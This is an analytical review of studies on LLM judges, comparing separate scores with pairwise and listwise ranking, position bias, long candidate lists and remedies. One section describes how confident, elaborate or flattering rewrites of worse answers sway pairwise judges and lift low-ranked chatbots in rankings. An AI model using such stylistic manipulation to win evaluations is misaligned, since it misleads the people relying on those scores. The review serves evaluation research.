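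GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart, but its separate scores didn't reflect the differences. Scoring each answer repeatedly seems to have recovered only a little of this information. In a pilot with 500 prompts and four answers to each, Landesberg averaged five scores per answer. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose by only three points. Landesberg also tried adjusting the scores of five judges for answer length, which also broke ties. Recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but the share of untied pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points.

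Both recovery figures equal, to within rounding, twice the accuracy in the third row minus 100%, which is what the formula gives when every pair has the same gap in quality. Landesberg therefore probably ignored the size of the gaps. Among the tied pairs, GPT-5 was right 94.1% of the time when the gap was large and 66.3% when it was small, so weighting by gap might have raised the pairwise figure. However, 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and these easy pairs raised recovery.

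The advantage of comparison is less certain with four answers. Landesberg ranked the answers to 3,741 prompts by their wins in the available comparisons, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six, comparison did worse than separate scores, with recovery falling from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

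These samples are small, and the second gave a result inconsistent with the main experiment. GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% of the possible gain in the small test but 21.0% in the main experiment. Both figures come from separate scoring, so the judging format can't explain the difference. Either something else about the test changed, or 40 prompts were too few for a reliable estimate.

### Answers that look better than they are

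Jeong and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether comparison misleads a judge. They used ordinary chatbot answers from MT-Bench and the chat portion of the RewardBench benchmark. They also used LLMBar-Adversarial, which has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks polished but doesn't. The judges are now old; the newest dates from August 2024. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human preference, in percent.

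| Judge | MT-Bench: separate | Pairwise | RewardBench chat: separate | Pairwise | LLMBar-Adversarial: separate | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 | 75.7 | 88.0 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 91.9 | 96.1 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 88.5 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

In every case, pairwise comparison was more accurate than separate scoring on ordinary answers but less accurate on deceptive ones. GPT-3.5's pairwise accuracy on the deceptive answers was 36.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it tended to prefer the polished answers. Judges that were better at the task lost less accuracy from comparison. GPT-4o lost under two percentage points, or six pairs out of 319.

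The MT-Bench columns exaggerate the benefit of comparison. On MT-Bench, which allows ties, Jeong and colleagues compared the scores exactly as the judge wrote them, so equal scores counted as a tie even when people preferred one answer. That may be why GPT-4o-mini's separate scores did nine points better than those of the stronger GPT-4o.

For the other two datasets, the researchers used finer scores. A model assigns a probability to each number it could write next, and they averaged the numbers using those probabilities as weights. A judge that gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5 produces a score of 4.4, even though it would normally write 4. With this method, GPT-4o's pairwise lead was 3.7 points on RewardBench, compared with 17 on MT-Bench. Some of the drop may be because the RewardBench pairs are easier, which leaves less room for improvement.

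The paper's main table gives Llama-3.1-8B a pairwise accuracy of 48.6% on the deceptive answers, but a later table gives 61.4%, so one of the two needs correcting. The later table's counts for four types of example add up to 196 correct answers out of 319, which matches its 61.4%. The main table also gives 61.4% as the model's accuracy with separate scores. If both 61.4% figures are right, comparing answers did not lower Llama's accuracy.

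### Analyzing separately, then comparing

To find out why comparison failed, Jeong and colleagues had a judge explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it went on to prefer. Two of the researchers did the checking themselves, and because they looked only at errors, the sample doesn't measure how often naming a flaw leads to the right verdict. But it suggests that in many failures the judge found the flaw and then weighed the evidence badly.

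Their remedy, PREPAIR, uses three prompts:

1. The judge analyzes answer A without seeing B.
2. The judge analyzes answer B without seeing A.
3. The judge receives both answers and both analyses, and chooses.

In one case, the instruction was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. Answer A lists many uses, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, while answer B describes one robotic vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 compared them directly, it chose A for its breadth. When it analyzed A alone, it pointed out that the instruction called for one example, and it then chose B.

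PREPAIR raised accuracy on the deceptive answers from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5, from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini, from 77.7% to 80.9% for GPT-4, and by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o. The researchers report an average relative improvement of 24.5% across six judges, using the lower Llama result. With the higher Llama result, the average relative improvement is 19.4%, or nine percentage points in absolute terms.

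A control shows that keeping the answers apart mattered for GPT-3.5. In the control, the judge still wrote a separate analysis of each answer, but with both answers in the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored only 37.6%, barely above its plain pairwise result. GPT-4o scored 86.2% with either version.

When GPT-3.5 wrote down criteria for the particular instruction before comparing the answers, its accuracy was 53.9%, almost the same as with PREPAIR. Combining the two methods gave 58.3%. A weak judge may therefore lose track of the instruction when it sees two answers, and reminding it what to check may help as much as hiding one of them.

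On MT-Bench, PREPAIR was about as accurate as a plain comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but about three points less accurate with GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. The extra analyses may slightly reduce accuracy when none of the answers is deceptive.

### Confidence, length and flattery

LLMBar's deceptive answers differ from the good ones in many ways. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) changed one feature at a time. They recorded which answer the judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. Then a model rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to keep the facts and any mistakes unchanged. The table shows how often the rewrite reversed the judge's preference, averaged over the three styles.

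| Judge | Separate scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

All three styles worked about equally well, with average reversal rates of around 35% in pairwise comparison and 9% with separate scores. Larger judges were not consistently harder to sway. The researchers combined verdicts from both orders of each pair, so a preference for the first answer shouldn't explain the result.

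A low reversal rate doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, because a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never reverse a verdict. Some reversals may have come from rewording alone, and testing neutral rewrites would have shown how many. Tripathi and colleagues say that this test measures how far a judge departs from its own earlier verdict, not whether either verdict is right.

Their other dataset, which does have right answers, contains 400 prompts that each ask a question and set three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The researchers told the judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to assess only whether answers followed these rules, which software can check. The judges compared an answer that followed all the rules with one that broke some. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply if that answer broke one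 or two rules, but the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed.

The dataset also includes pairs in which both answers follow every rule, so the correct verdict is a tie. Separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the judge. In pairwise comparison, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. They tended to choose the answer with the more assertive, elaborate or flattering style.

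GPT-5 showed the same reluctance to declare ties in Landesberg's experiment, where it helped because the reference scores usually favored one answer and GPT-5 could often identify which. When two answers are equally good on the stated criterion, a judge that still picks one has to base its choice on something else.

This also makes it possible to manipulate a ranking of models. Tripathi and colleagues calculated ratings for six chatbots from their MT-Bench answers, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. Those chatbots climbed well up the ranking when Llama-3.3-70B was the pairwise judge. Rankings based on separate scores changed less.

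### Choosing among four answers

Pairwise verdicts don't always produce a consistent ranking. In another test by Tripathi and colleagues, Llama-3-8B preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 10.8% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the 70B version. A listwise prompt avoids such contradictions by asking for a single ranking of all the answers.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compares listwise ranking with separate scores on 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in each set differ mainly in style, such as how formal or technical they are, and each prompt calls for one of those styles. For example, a short, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a casual one suits a request to explain it to teenagers. The table shows how often each method put the right answer first. Random choice would score 25%.

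| Judge | Separate scores | Listwise ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.0% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.2% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.6% | 49.3% |

Listwise ranking beat separate scoring by 15 to 18 points, but ties are again a likely cause. The right answer counts as chosen only if its score is strictly higher than the other three, so a tie for first place counts as a failure. This could explain why Qwen2.5-7B did worse than random choice with separate scores.

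The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did much better with finer scores. What Zhou and Li call the verifier method calculates the score from the probabilities a model assigns to particular words, so exact ties should be rare. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right answer 43.8% of the time, seven percentage points more than with listwise ranking.

Listwise rankings were also less stable than separate scores. Zhou and Li worded each request in three ways and checked whether the judge put all four answers in the same order every time. Qwen3-235B did so for 16% of requests with listwise ranking and 40% with separate scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 10% and 42%. The test is strict, because a judge that always picks the same winner still fails if it swaps the bottom two answers. Frequent ties may also make separate scores look more stable than the judgments behind them.

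Small judges may gain nothing from seeing four answers together. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), Wang, Brahman and colleagues tested 13 models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where the judge must pick the best of four answers. Average accuracy was 17.3% with separate scores, 19.7% with pairwise comparison and 21.0% with listwise ranking. All three are below the 25% expected from guessing, so their order is weak evidence that one method works better than another.

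The averages also combine opposite results from different models. Mistral-7B scored 7.9% with separate scores and 30.6% with listwise ranking, while Qwen3-8B scored 32.2% and 15.3%. Anyone using a small model as a judge would have to test both formats on that model.

The researchers then gave five of the small judges up to 16 answers that one model had written to the same prompt. These answers were very similar, and scoring them separately worked better than either form of comparison. Accuracy with comparison sometimes fell as the number of answers grew.

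The best method in both tests was a different kind of separate score, in which the judge reads an answer without the instruction and guesses what the instruction was. The score is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction, so off-topic answers score poorly. This method averaged 34.5% on RewardBench 2. For weak judges, the choice of scoring method mattered more than whether they saw the answers together.

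### Solutions to mathematics problems

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because each final answer is right or wrong. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, write 64 solutions to each of 256 competition problems. The same model then chose among the solutions by two methods. In the first, it judged each solution separately as correct or incorrect, several times. In the second, it saw up to 16 solutions together and picked the best, then chose among the group winners in a final round.

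| Method of choosing | Correct final answers | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random solution | 60.0% | 0% |
| Most common final answer | 68.4% | 33% |
| Separate verdicts | 69.1% | 36% |
| Joint selection, once | 72.1% | 48% |
| Joint selection, eight times, then a vote | 73.4% | 53% |
| Best possible choice | 85.2% | 100% |

The last column applies Landesberg's recovery formula to the paper's accuracy figures. Joint selection beat separate verdicts by three percentage points, or about eight of the 256 problems. The difference is modest, but ties are less likely to explain it than in the experiments with single scores, because the separate method combined several verdicts.

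The number of solutions in each prompt barely affected accuracy, which stayed between 72.1% and 72.6% after one tournament with groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Including a second solution was apparently enough to get the benefit of comparison. The prompts contained summaries of the solutions instead of the full reasoning, which probably made the larger groups easier to handle.

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) suggest in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* that comparison helps by showing the judge where a mistake may be. Language models often overlook a mistake in a long solution but can identify it when told where to look. If two solutions agree until the fourth step and then diverge, at least one of them has probably gone wrong there, a clue that a judge with only one solution lacks.

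Joint selection also lets the judge see which answer is most common, because Toshniwal and colleagues prompt the judge to group the solutions by final answer. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a form of voting, but not all of it can, because taking the most common answer did worse than either judging method.

Zhao and colleagues score solutions separately and compare them only when the top scores are close. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes 200 solutions and checks each one repeatedly, and the average of these checks is the solution's score. If several solutions score within 0.05 of the best, the model compares them in pairs, and the solution that wins the most comparisons is the final choice. The researchers report that leaving out the comparisons substantially lowered accuracy on one of their four benchmarks, MATH.

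Separate scores were enough to identify the correct answer in one of their examples, a problem that Gemini solved only once in 200 attempts. The correct solution scored 0.98. The most common wrong answer, which appeared 124 times and would have won a vote, scored 0.36. The two scores were far enough apart that no direct comparison was needed.

A small model can also learn to select a correct solution from several. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts containing 2 to 16 solutions, of which at least one and at most half were correct. The trained model chose better than both the untrained model and a vote, on mathematics and on code. This suggests that small judges struggle with comparison partly because they have not been trained for it, though the experiment did not include separate scores as a control.

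### Questions that need a comparison

Some questions are hard to answer by judging each option separately. If the task is to find the closest match to a phrase, a judge can't know whether a fairly close match is the closest without seeing the other options. The option "none of the above" is also meaningless without them.

*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) studies models that choose from a fixed list, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. Its method puts all the options in one prompt, numbers them, and reads off the probability that the model would answer with each number, without generating any text. Using Qwen3.5-4B without extra training, the method chose correctly on 81.4% of 231 questions. Another system that used the same model to score each option separately reached 76.2%.

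The difference is 12 questions, and the two systems may differ in other ways besides whether the options share a prompt. A better test would use one system for both methods and report the comparative questions separately. If Li and Wagle are right, most of the 12 should be comparative questions.

### Comparing during training

Developers train some judges on pairs of answers in which one is preferred, but these judges then score each answer separately. In Zhou and Li's experiment, the strongest model of this type had 8 billion parameters and put the right answer first 49.2% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the far larger Qwen3-235B with listwise ranking. The smaller model also ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings of a request 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

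Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit for judges that assess descriptions of images in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to rank three answers: a correct one, one that misdescribed the image, and one that also reasoned badly. Although the training data contained no scores, the correlation between the judge's separate scores and human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.476. Training on pairs made from the same answers instead raised it to 0.458.

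The reported correlations are probably too high. In the paper's main table, the overall correlation for this judge before training is also 0.404, but the average across the 14 individual datasets is 0.30. After training on a smaller sample, both figures improve, to 0.466 overall and 0.35 on average. Park and colleagues may have calculated the overall figure as one correlation across all the data, which can be higher if a judge can tell easy datasets from hard ones.

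Their paper also reports pairwise and listwise results for each judge, but these can't show which format is most accurate because the researchers measured each one differently. They used correlation for scores, accuracy for pairs and distance between orderings for rankings.

### When relative verdicts are more accurate

The size of the advantage depends heavily on how finely the separate scores distinguish between answers. The table arranges the main results accordingly. The figures are percentages of correct choices, and the first row counts a tie as half correct.

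| Test and judge | Form of the separate scores | Separate | Relative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena pairs, GPT-5 | One score, about 20 values in use | 60.5 | 80.6 | +20.1 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4o | One written score | 52.3 | 69.4 | +17.1 |
| RMGAP, Qwen2.5-7B | One written score | 20.0 | 36.8 | +16.8 |
| Competition mathematics, QwQ-32B | Several yes-or-no verdicts | 69.1 | 72.1 | +3.0 |
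| RewardBench chat, GPT-4o | Weighted by probability | 90.2 | 93.9 | +3.7 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial, GPT-4o | Weighted by probability | 87.8 | 85.9 | −1.9 |
| RMGAP, Qwen2.5-7B | Word probability | 43.8 | 36.8 | −7.0 |

Comparison beat a single written score by 17 to 20 points. Against finer scores, it did between four points better and seven points worse. The tests differ in other ways, but the two RMGAP rows use the same model and answers, and there the finer score reversed the result. Users often can't get probabilities from commercial models, which gives them a stronger reason to compare. Landesberg's pilot suggests that averaging repeated scores is only a partial substitute.

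Ties aside, comparison is most likely to help when the other answers contain information about the criterion, as when two mathematical solutions diverge at one step or the question is which option fits best. It is most likely to hurt when the answers are equally good on the criterion but differ in style, or when a polished answer hides a failure to follow the instruction. Better judges resisted the deceptive answers in LLMBar, but Llama-3.3-70B was no harder to sway with an assertive rewrite than a model one-twentieth its size. No one has repeated either test with the strongest judges of late 2026.

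These experiments leave batch scoring largely untested, because in the relative formats the judge both sees the answers together and has to choose between them. Hsee's experiments with people suggest that the difference between formats comes from seeing the options together, while the judges' tendency to avoid ties suggests that it comes from having to choose. An experiment could separate the two by showing a judge both answers and asking for a score for each, with ties allowed. If an assertive rewrite reversed fewer verdicts in that format than in pairwise comparison, having to choose would be part of the problem.

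## How order and the number of samples change the verdict

A single verdict between two answers can't show whether the judge has a real preference or a position bias. The usual test is to swap the answers and check whether the judge chooses the same one again. A judge that goes by position will choose the same slot, which now holds the other answer. In a longer list, position can affect the verdict in more ways, and the judge may also be worse at recognizing the best candidate.

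### Swapping two samples

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. Four models each summarized every article at about the same length, which gave six pairs of summaries per article and 1,200 pairs in all. Four judges compared each pair in both orders and had to name a winner. They did this once with the article before the summaries and once with it after. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the judge chose the same slot in both orders.

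| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Second slot twice | Article last: first slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

The swap-flip rate, which is the sum of the two slots, ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. In seven of the eight cases, the judge favored the summary next to the article. Moving the article reversed DeepSeek's bias, so the direction of the bias depends on the prompt as well as the model.

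Some flips are noise. A judge that chose at random would pick the same slot before and after a swap half the time. To measure the noise, Zarei and colleagues sent identical prompts three times for 50 of the articles, with the article at the end of the prompt. If order had no effect, verdicts would change about as often after a swap as on a repeat. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts when the prompt stayed the same and about 46% when the summaries swapped places, so order caused nearly all of its flips. GPT-OSS-120b changed 15% on repetition and 21% to 26% on swapping, so more than half of its flips may be noise.

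Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, found an even clearer difference in four small open models. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the model.

### Separating preference from bias

If a judge's verdicts vary between calls, win rates in the two orders are enough to estimate both its preference and its bias. *DIAL* (2026) draws on a statistical approach from the 1970s that adds an order effect to a model of paired comparisons. In its simplest form:

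log(p / (1 − p)) = d + b when A comes first, and d − b when A comes second

Here p is the chance that the judge chooses A, d is its preference for A over B, and b is its bias toward the first slot. Suppose A wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The left-hand side is 1.39 in the first case and −0.41 in the second. Half the sum gives d = 0.49, and half the difference gives b = 0.90. Without the bias, A would win about 62% of the time.

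A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt reveals less, because its verdict shows only whether the total is above or below zero. Swapping the answers flips the verdict when b is larger than d in size, so the judge has only a weak preference between them. Its verdict on such a pair should be unreliable, and Shaik and colleagues' results fit this. Their judges' original verdicts were right 60% to 69% of the time on pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap, but only 47% to 51% of the time on pairs where it flipped, about the same as guessing.

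Zarei and colleagues likewise suspect that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. They found that the summaries in flipped pairs were barely more similar in wording than those in stable pairs. This is at most weak evidence against their explanation, since two summaries can use different words and be equally good.

### Newer judges and averages that hide flips

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 judges, including several released in early 2026. They showed each judge pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench in both orders and calculated how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half. This difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore chose its favored slot about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, worse than the smaller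 GPT-5.4-mini at 0.013.

Two of the most biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also highly consistent when they repeated a judgment, so checking only their consistency would have made them look reliable.

The score on this measure can be low even when order affects the verdicts, because flips toward the first slot cancel flips toward the second. In the summary experiment with the article last, GPT-OSS-120b chose the first slot in both orders on 11.3% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 12.3%. Its verdict therefore changed with the order on almost a quarter of the pairs, yet Norman and colleagues' formula would give it a bias of about 0.005, close to the scores of the best judges in their study.

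A judge's bias on one task may also predict its bias on another poorly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias score of 0.041 on the chatbot answers, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, it strongly preferred the second slot. Among the 908 pairs where its choice depended on order, it chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 pairs and whichever came first both times in only one.

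*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a bias toward the first position that may instead be a judge's preference for its own writing. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the judge's majority verdict on that question. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favored answer A on 72% of questions, which Yagubyan attributes to A coming first. But the experiment shuffled the order between trials, so A shouldn't always have come first. GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A, while the larger GPT-4o had written every answer B. Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have preferred its own answers.

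The 13.6% figure reflects both chance and any effect of order, since both varied between trials. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini's figure fell to 2.8%. If the order still varied in those runs, it could have affected only a few questions.

Order may also matter less when comparing whole models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), individual verdicts varied between identical calls, but the stronger of two models won overall in all ten runs, whichever position its answers were in. The two models were clearly unequal, so the result may not hold for models of similar strength.

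### Lists of candidates

With more than two samples, researchers can shuffle the list and check how much the ranking changes. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, had Llama 3.3 70B rank films for a user based on films the user had liked. They then reversed the list and asked again. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

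Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings have a tau of about 0. The average tau was 0.67 with 10 films, 0.55 with 20 and 0.47 with 30. Thirty films make 435 pairs, so a tau of 0.47 means that reversing the list changed the order of about 115 of them.

*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) shows that correcting a model until each position has an equal chance of being picked doesn't guarantee consistent rankings. A judge that ranked candidates at random would favor no position, yet two of its rankings would agree, on average, on only half of the pairs.

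STELLA measures how a model's choices depend on position and then corrects for it. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked lists of films, STELLA spread the top places more evenly across positions and put a relevant film in the top five 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the uncorrected model. But its rankings were less consistent when researchers shuffled 25 candidates and repeated the ranking. The average tau between rankings was 0.12, compared with 0.64 for the uncorrected model. STELLA learns only from the model's top pick in each of up to ten rounds, so it may have little information about the order of the other candidates.

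In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), over 15,000 rankings of five responses, the chance of coming first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% by position, close to the ideal 20%. No position had a large advantage on average, but the judges could still rank the same five responses differently after a shuffle.

### From 5 candidates to 160

The most detailed study of long lists is *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), by Lin, Seth and colleagues. Each prompt contained a question and between 5 and 160 candidates, exactly one of which was right. The tasks included finding a relevant passage (HotpotQA), choosing a medical diagnosis (MIMIC) and classifying scientific papers. This is closer to a multiple-choice exam than to grading essays, but the format is the same as asking a listwise judge for the best sample. Accuracy fell on every task:

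| Model and task | 5 candidates | 160 candidates | 640 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, passages | 88.0% | 28.7% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passages | 95.3% | 62.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B, passages | 99.3% | 91.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4, diagnoses | 98.5% | 77.5% | 49.0% |

Some decline in accuracy is inevitable, because a longer list is more likely to include a convincing wrong answer. Asking the models to reason first, criticize their own choice or compare candidates in pairs sometimes raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell as the list grew.

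Lin and colleagues then measured the models' confidence by the probability of writing each candidate's number. The gap between the right answer and the most probable wrong one shrank as the list grew. In one model, the average probability of the right answer fell from 0.88 with 5 candidates to 0.44 with 160, while that of the most probable wrong answer rose from 0.11 to 0.22.

The researchers conclude that the models' loss of confidence in the right answer mattered more than stronger competition from wrong answers. Their measure doesn't separate these explanations well. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so every new candidate takes some probability from the right answer, even if the model's assessment of that answer hasn't changed. The strongest wrong answer loses probability too, but a longer list is more likely to contain an even stronger one.

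### Is the prompt just too long?

A prompt with more candidates is also longer, and language models often do worse with long prompts. To test whether length explained the drops in accuracy, Lin and colleagues left the candidates unchanged and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. On the passage task, average accuracy rose for two models and fell by less than half a percentage point for the third. On the diagnosis task, it fell by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Added length can therefore lower accuracy, but by far less than the drops in the table.

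The added text was a short statement that it contained nothing relevant, repeated many times, which is much easier to ignore than 155 plausible diagnoses. A second control used real candidates but made the wrong ones longer. With 160 candidates, this increased the prompt from about 13,000 tokens to 20,000 but did not consistently reproduce the loss from adding candidates. Accuracy also fell in the paper-classification task, even though its options were so short that all 160 came to about 1,400 tokens.

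The amount of attention the models paid to different parts of the list didn't predict which passages they chose. With 80 passages, both Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini tended to choose early ones, even though Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini attended more to later passages.

### Early favorites

The preference for early candidates grew as the list got longer. With 160 possible diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%, although the right answers were spread evenly. The pattern remained when the researchers numbered the candidates in reverse, so a preference for low numbers alone doesn't explain it.

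Lin and colleagues then tested whether the right answer could displace an early favorite. They removed the right answer, recorded which wrong candidate the model preferred, and put the right answer back at different points in the list. The later it appeared, the more often the model stayed with the wrong candidate. Some stronger models recovered slightly when the right answer was near the end.

The experiment measured only the final choice and its probabilities, after the model had processed the whole list, so it doesn't show whether the model picks a favorite early and sticks with it. Not all models favor the start of the list. Llama-3.2-3B favored later positions in the 2026 film experiment, so a user can't remove the problem by always placing candidates in a particular part of the list.

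### Single-item judging has an order too

A judge that scores one sample at a time avoids these problems, but not every effect of order. Its prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each, and the order of that list can affect which score the judge chooses. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this on six open-weight judges. They used ten orders of a five-point scale, with each score appearing in every position equally often, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the first option 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost none.

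The researchers also compared scores averaged over the ten orders with scores averaged over ten repeats of the usual order. On prompts with four rival answers, the top answer changed 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may come from ties. Repeating one order at temperature 0 usually gives the same whole number each time, so answers can tie, while averaging over different orders produces fractions that can separate them. That would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts despite its low position bias.

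When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, changing the order of the criteria also shifted a criterion's average score by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

These results weaken the case for single-item judging as a neutral baseline. However, a user can list the score options in the same order for every answer, so all the answers face the same bias. In a pair or list, one answer has to come first, so the order can affect each answer differently.

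Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect. Adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over different orders helped most with strongly biased judges. Using three orders gave 70% of the gain in agreement with humans that ten orders gave, while repeating one order ten times gave 8% of that gain.

### Remedies for pairs

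Judging a pair in both orders takes two calls. The user accepts a winner if the verdicts agree and records a tie otherwise. This discards little information if verdicts that flip with the order are no better than guesses, as they were in Shaik and colleagues' experiment. They also trained a simple classifier to predict flips from the judge's internal activity during the first call, which could identify the pairs that need a second. Given one pair that would flip and one that wouldn't, the classifier rated the first as more likely to flip between 62% and 85% of the time, depending on the judge. The method requires access to the model's internals, and they haven't tested how many calls it would save.

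Allowing the judge to declare a tie can make its verdicts less consistent between the two orders. In Zarei and colleagues' main test, it increased total disagreement between orders in six of eight cases, partly because judges declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet when the article came first, its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%.

A tie option worked better when the judge first analyzed each summary separately, then used the same analyses in both orders to compare the summaries on one criterion at a time. Together, the tie option and separate analyses reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without either. However, the judges called a tie in both orders on more than half of the comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%. The study had no human ratings, so it isn't clear how many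 of those ties were correct.

### Remedies for lists

The simplest remedy for a list is to shuffle it several times and combine the results, which requires one call per shuffle. With batch scoring, the user averages each sample's scores, as Korikov and colleagues did. With listwise ranking, a common method is the Borda count, which gives a sample one point for every other sample ranked below it. In a list of 16, a sample that comes first, fourth and second in three rankings gets 15 + 12 + 14 = 41 out of a possible 45 points.

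In Bito and colleagues' 2026 experiment with Llama-3.2-3B and 25 films, combining the rankings from three shuffled lists raised the average tau, a measure of consistency, from 0.64 to 0.75. Repeatedly selecting the best film and removing it until none remained raised tau to 0.83, but took 25 calls. Greater consistency doesn't guarantee better choices. In the 2025 study, repeated selection found more relevant items than a single ranking did for films, but fewer for books.

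More repeats bring diminishing returns. Yagubyan found that a majority of three votes matched the 50-vote verdict about 90% of the time, and that reaching 95% took 11 votes. But as with averaged scores, repeating the same order doesn't remove a bias.

Staged selection picks a winner from each small group and then compares the winners. Toshniwal and colleagues used it for mathematical solutions, and Lin and colleagues tested it on 160 passages with Llama-3.1-8B. Lin and colleagues also tested a shuffling method that collects the model's choices from several orders and, if they differ, asks the model to choose among them.

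| Method | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 57.5% | 1 |
| Several shuffled lists, then a final choice | 76.5% | 5.76 |
| Small groups, then further rounds | 71.0% | 42 |

The result for shuffling is doubtful because, elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues report an average accuracy of 54.4% over five runs with the same method, model, task and number of candidates. That is below the accuracy of a single list, so one of the two figures must be wrong or come from a different setup.

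The 42 calls for staged selection are consistent with groups of five, which need 32 calls in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1. Larger groups were generally more accurate in this test and would need fewer calls (nine for groups of 20). The method's main weakness is that a good candidate can't return after losing in an early round.

### An example with 16 answers

Suppose a user has 16 answers to one question and wants the best. The table compares the number of calls with the total number of answers the judge reads, counting an answer each time it appears in a prompt.

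| Method | Calls | Answers read |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 1 | 16 |
| One list and its reverse | 2 | 32 |
| Groups of four, then a final | 5 | 20 |
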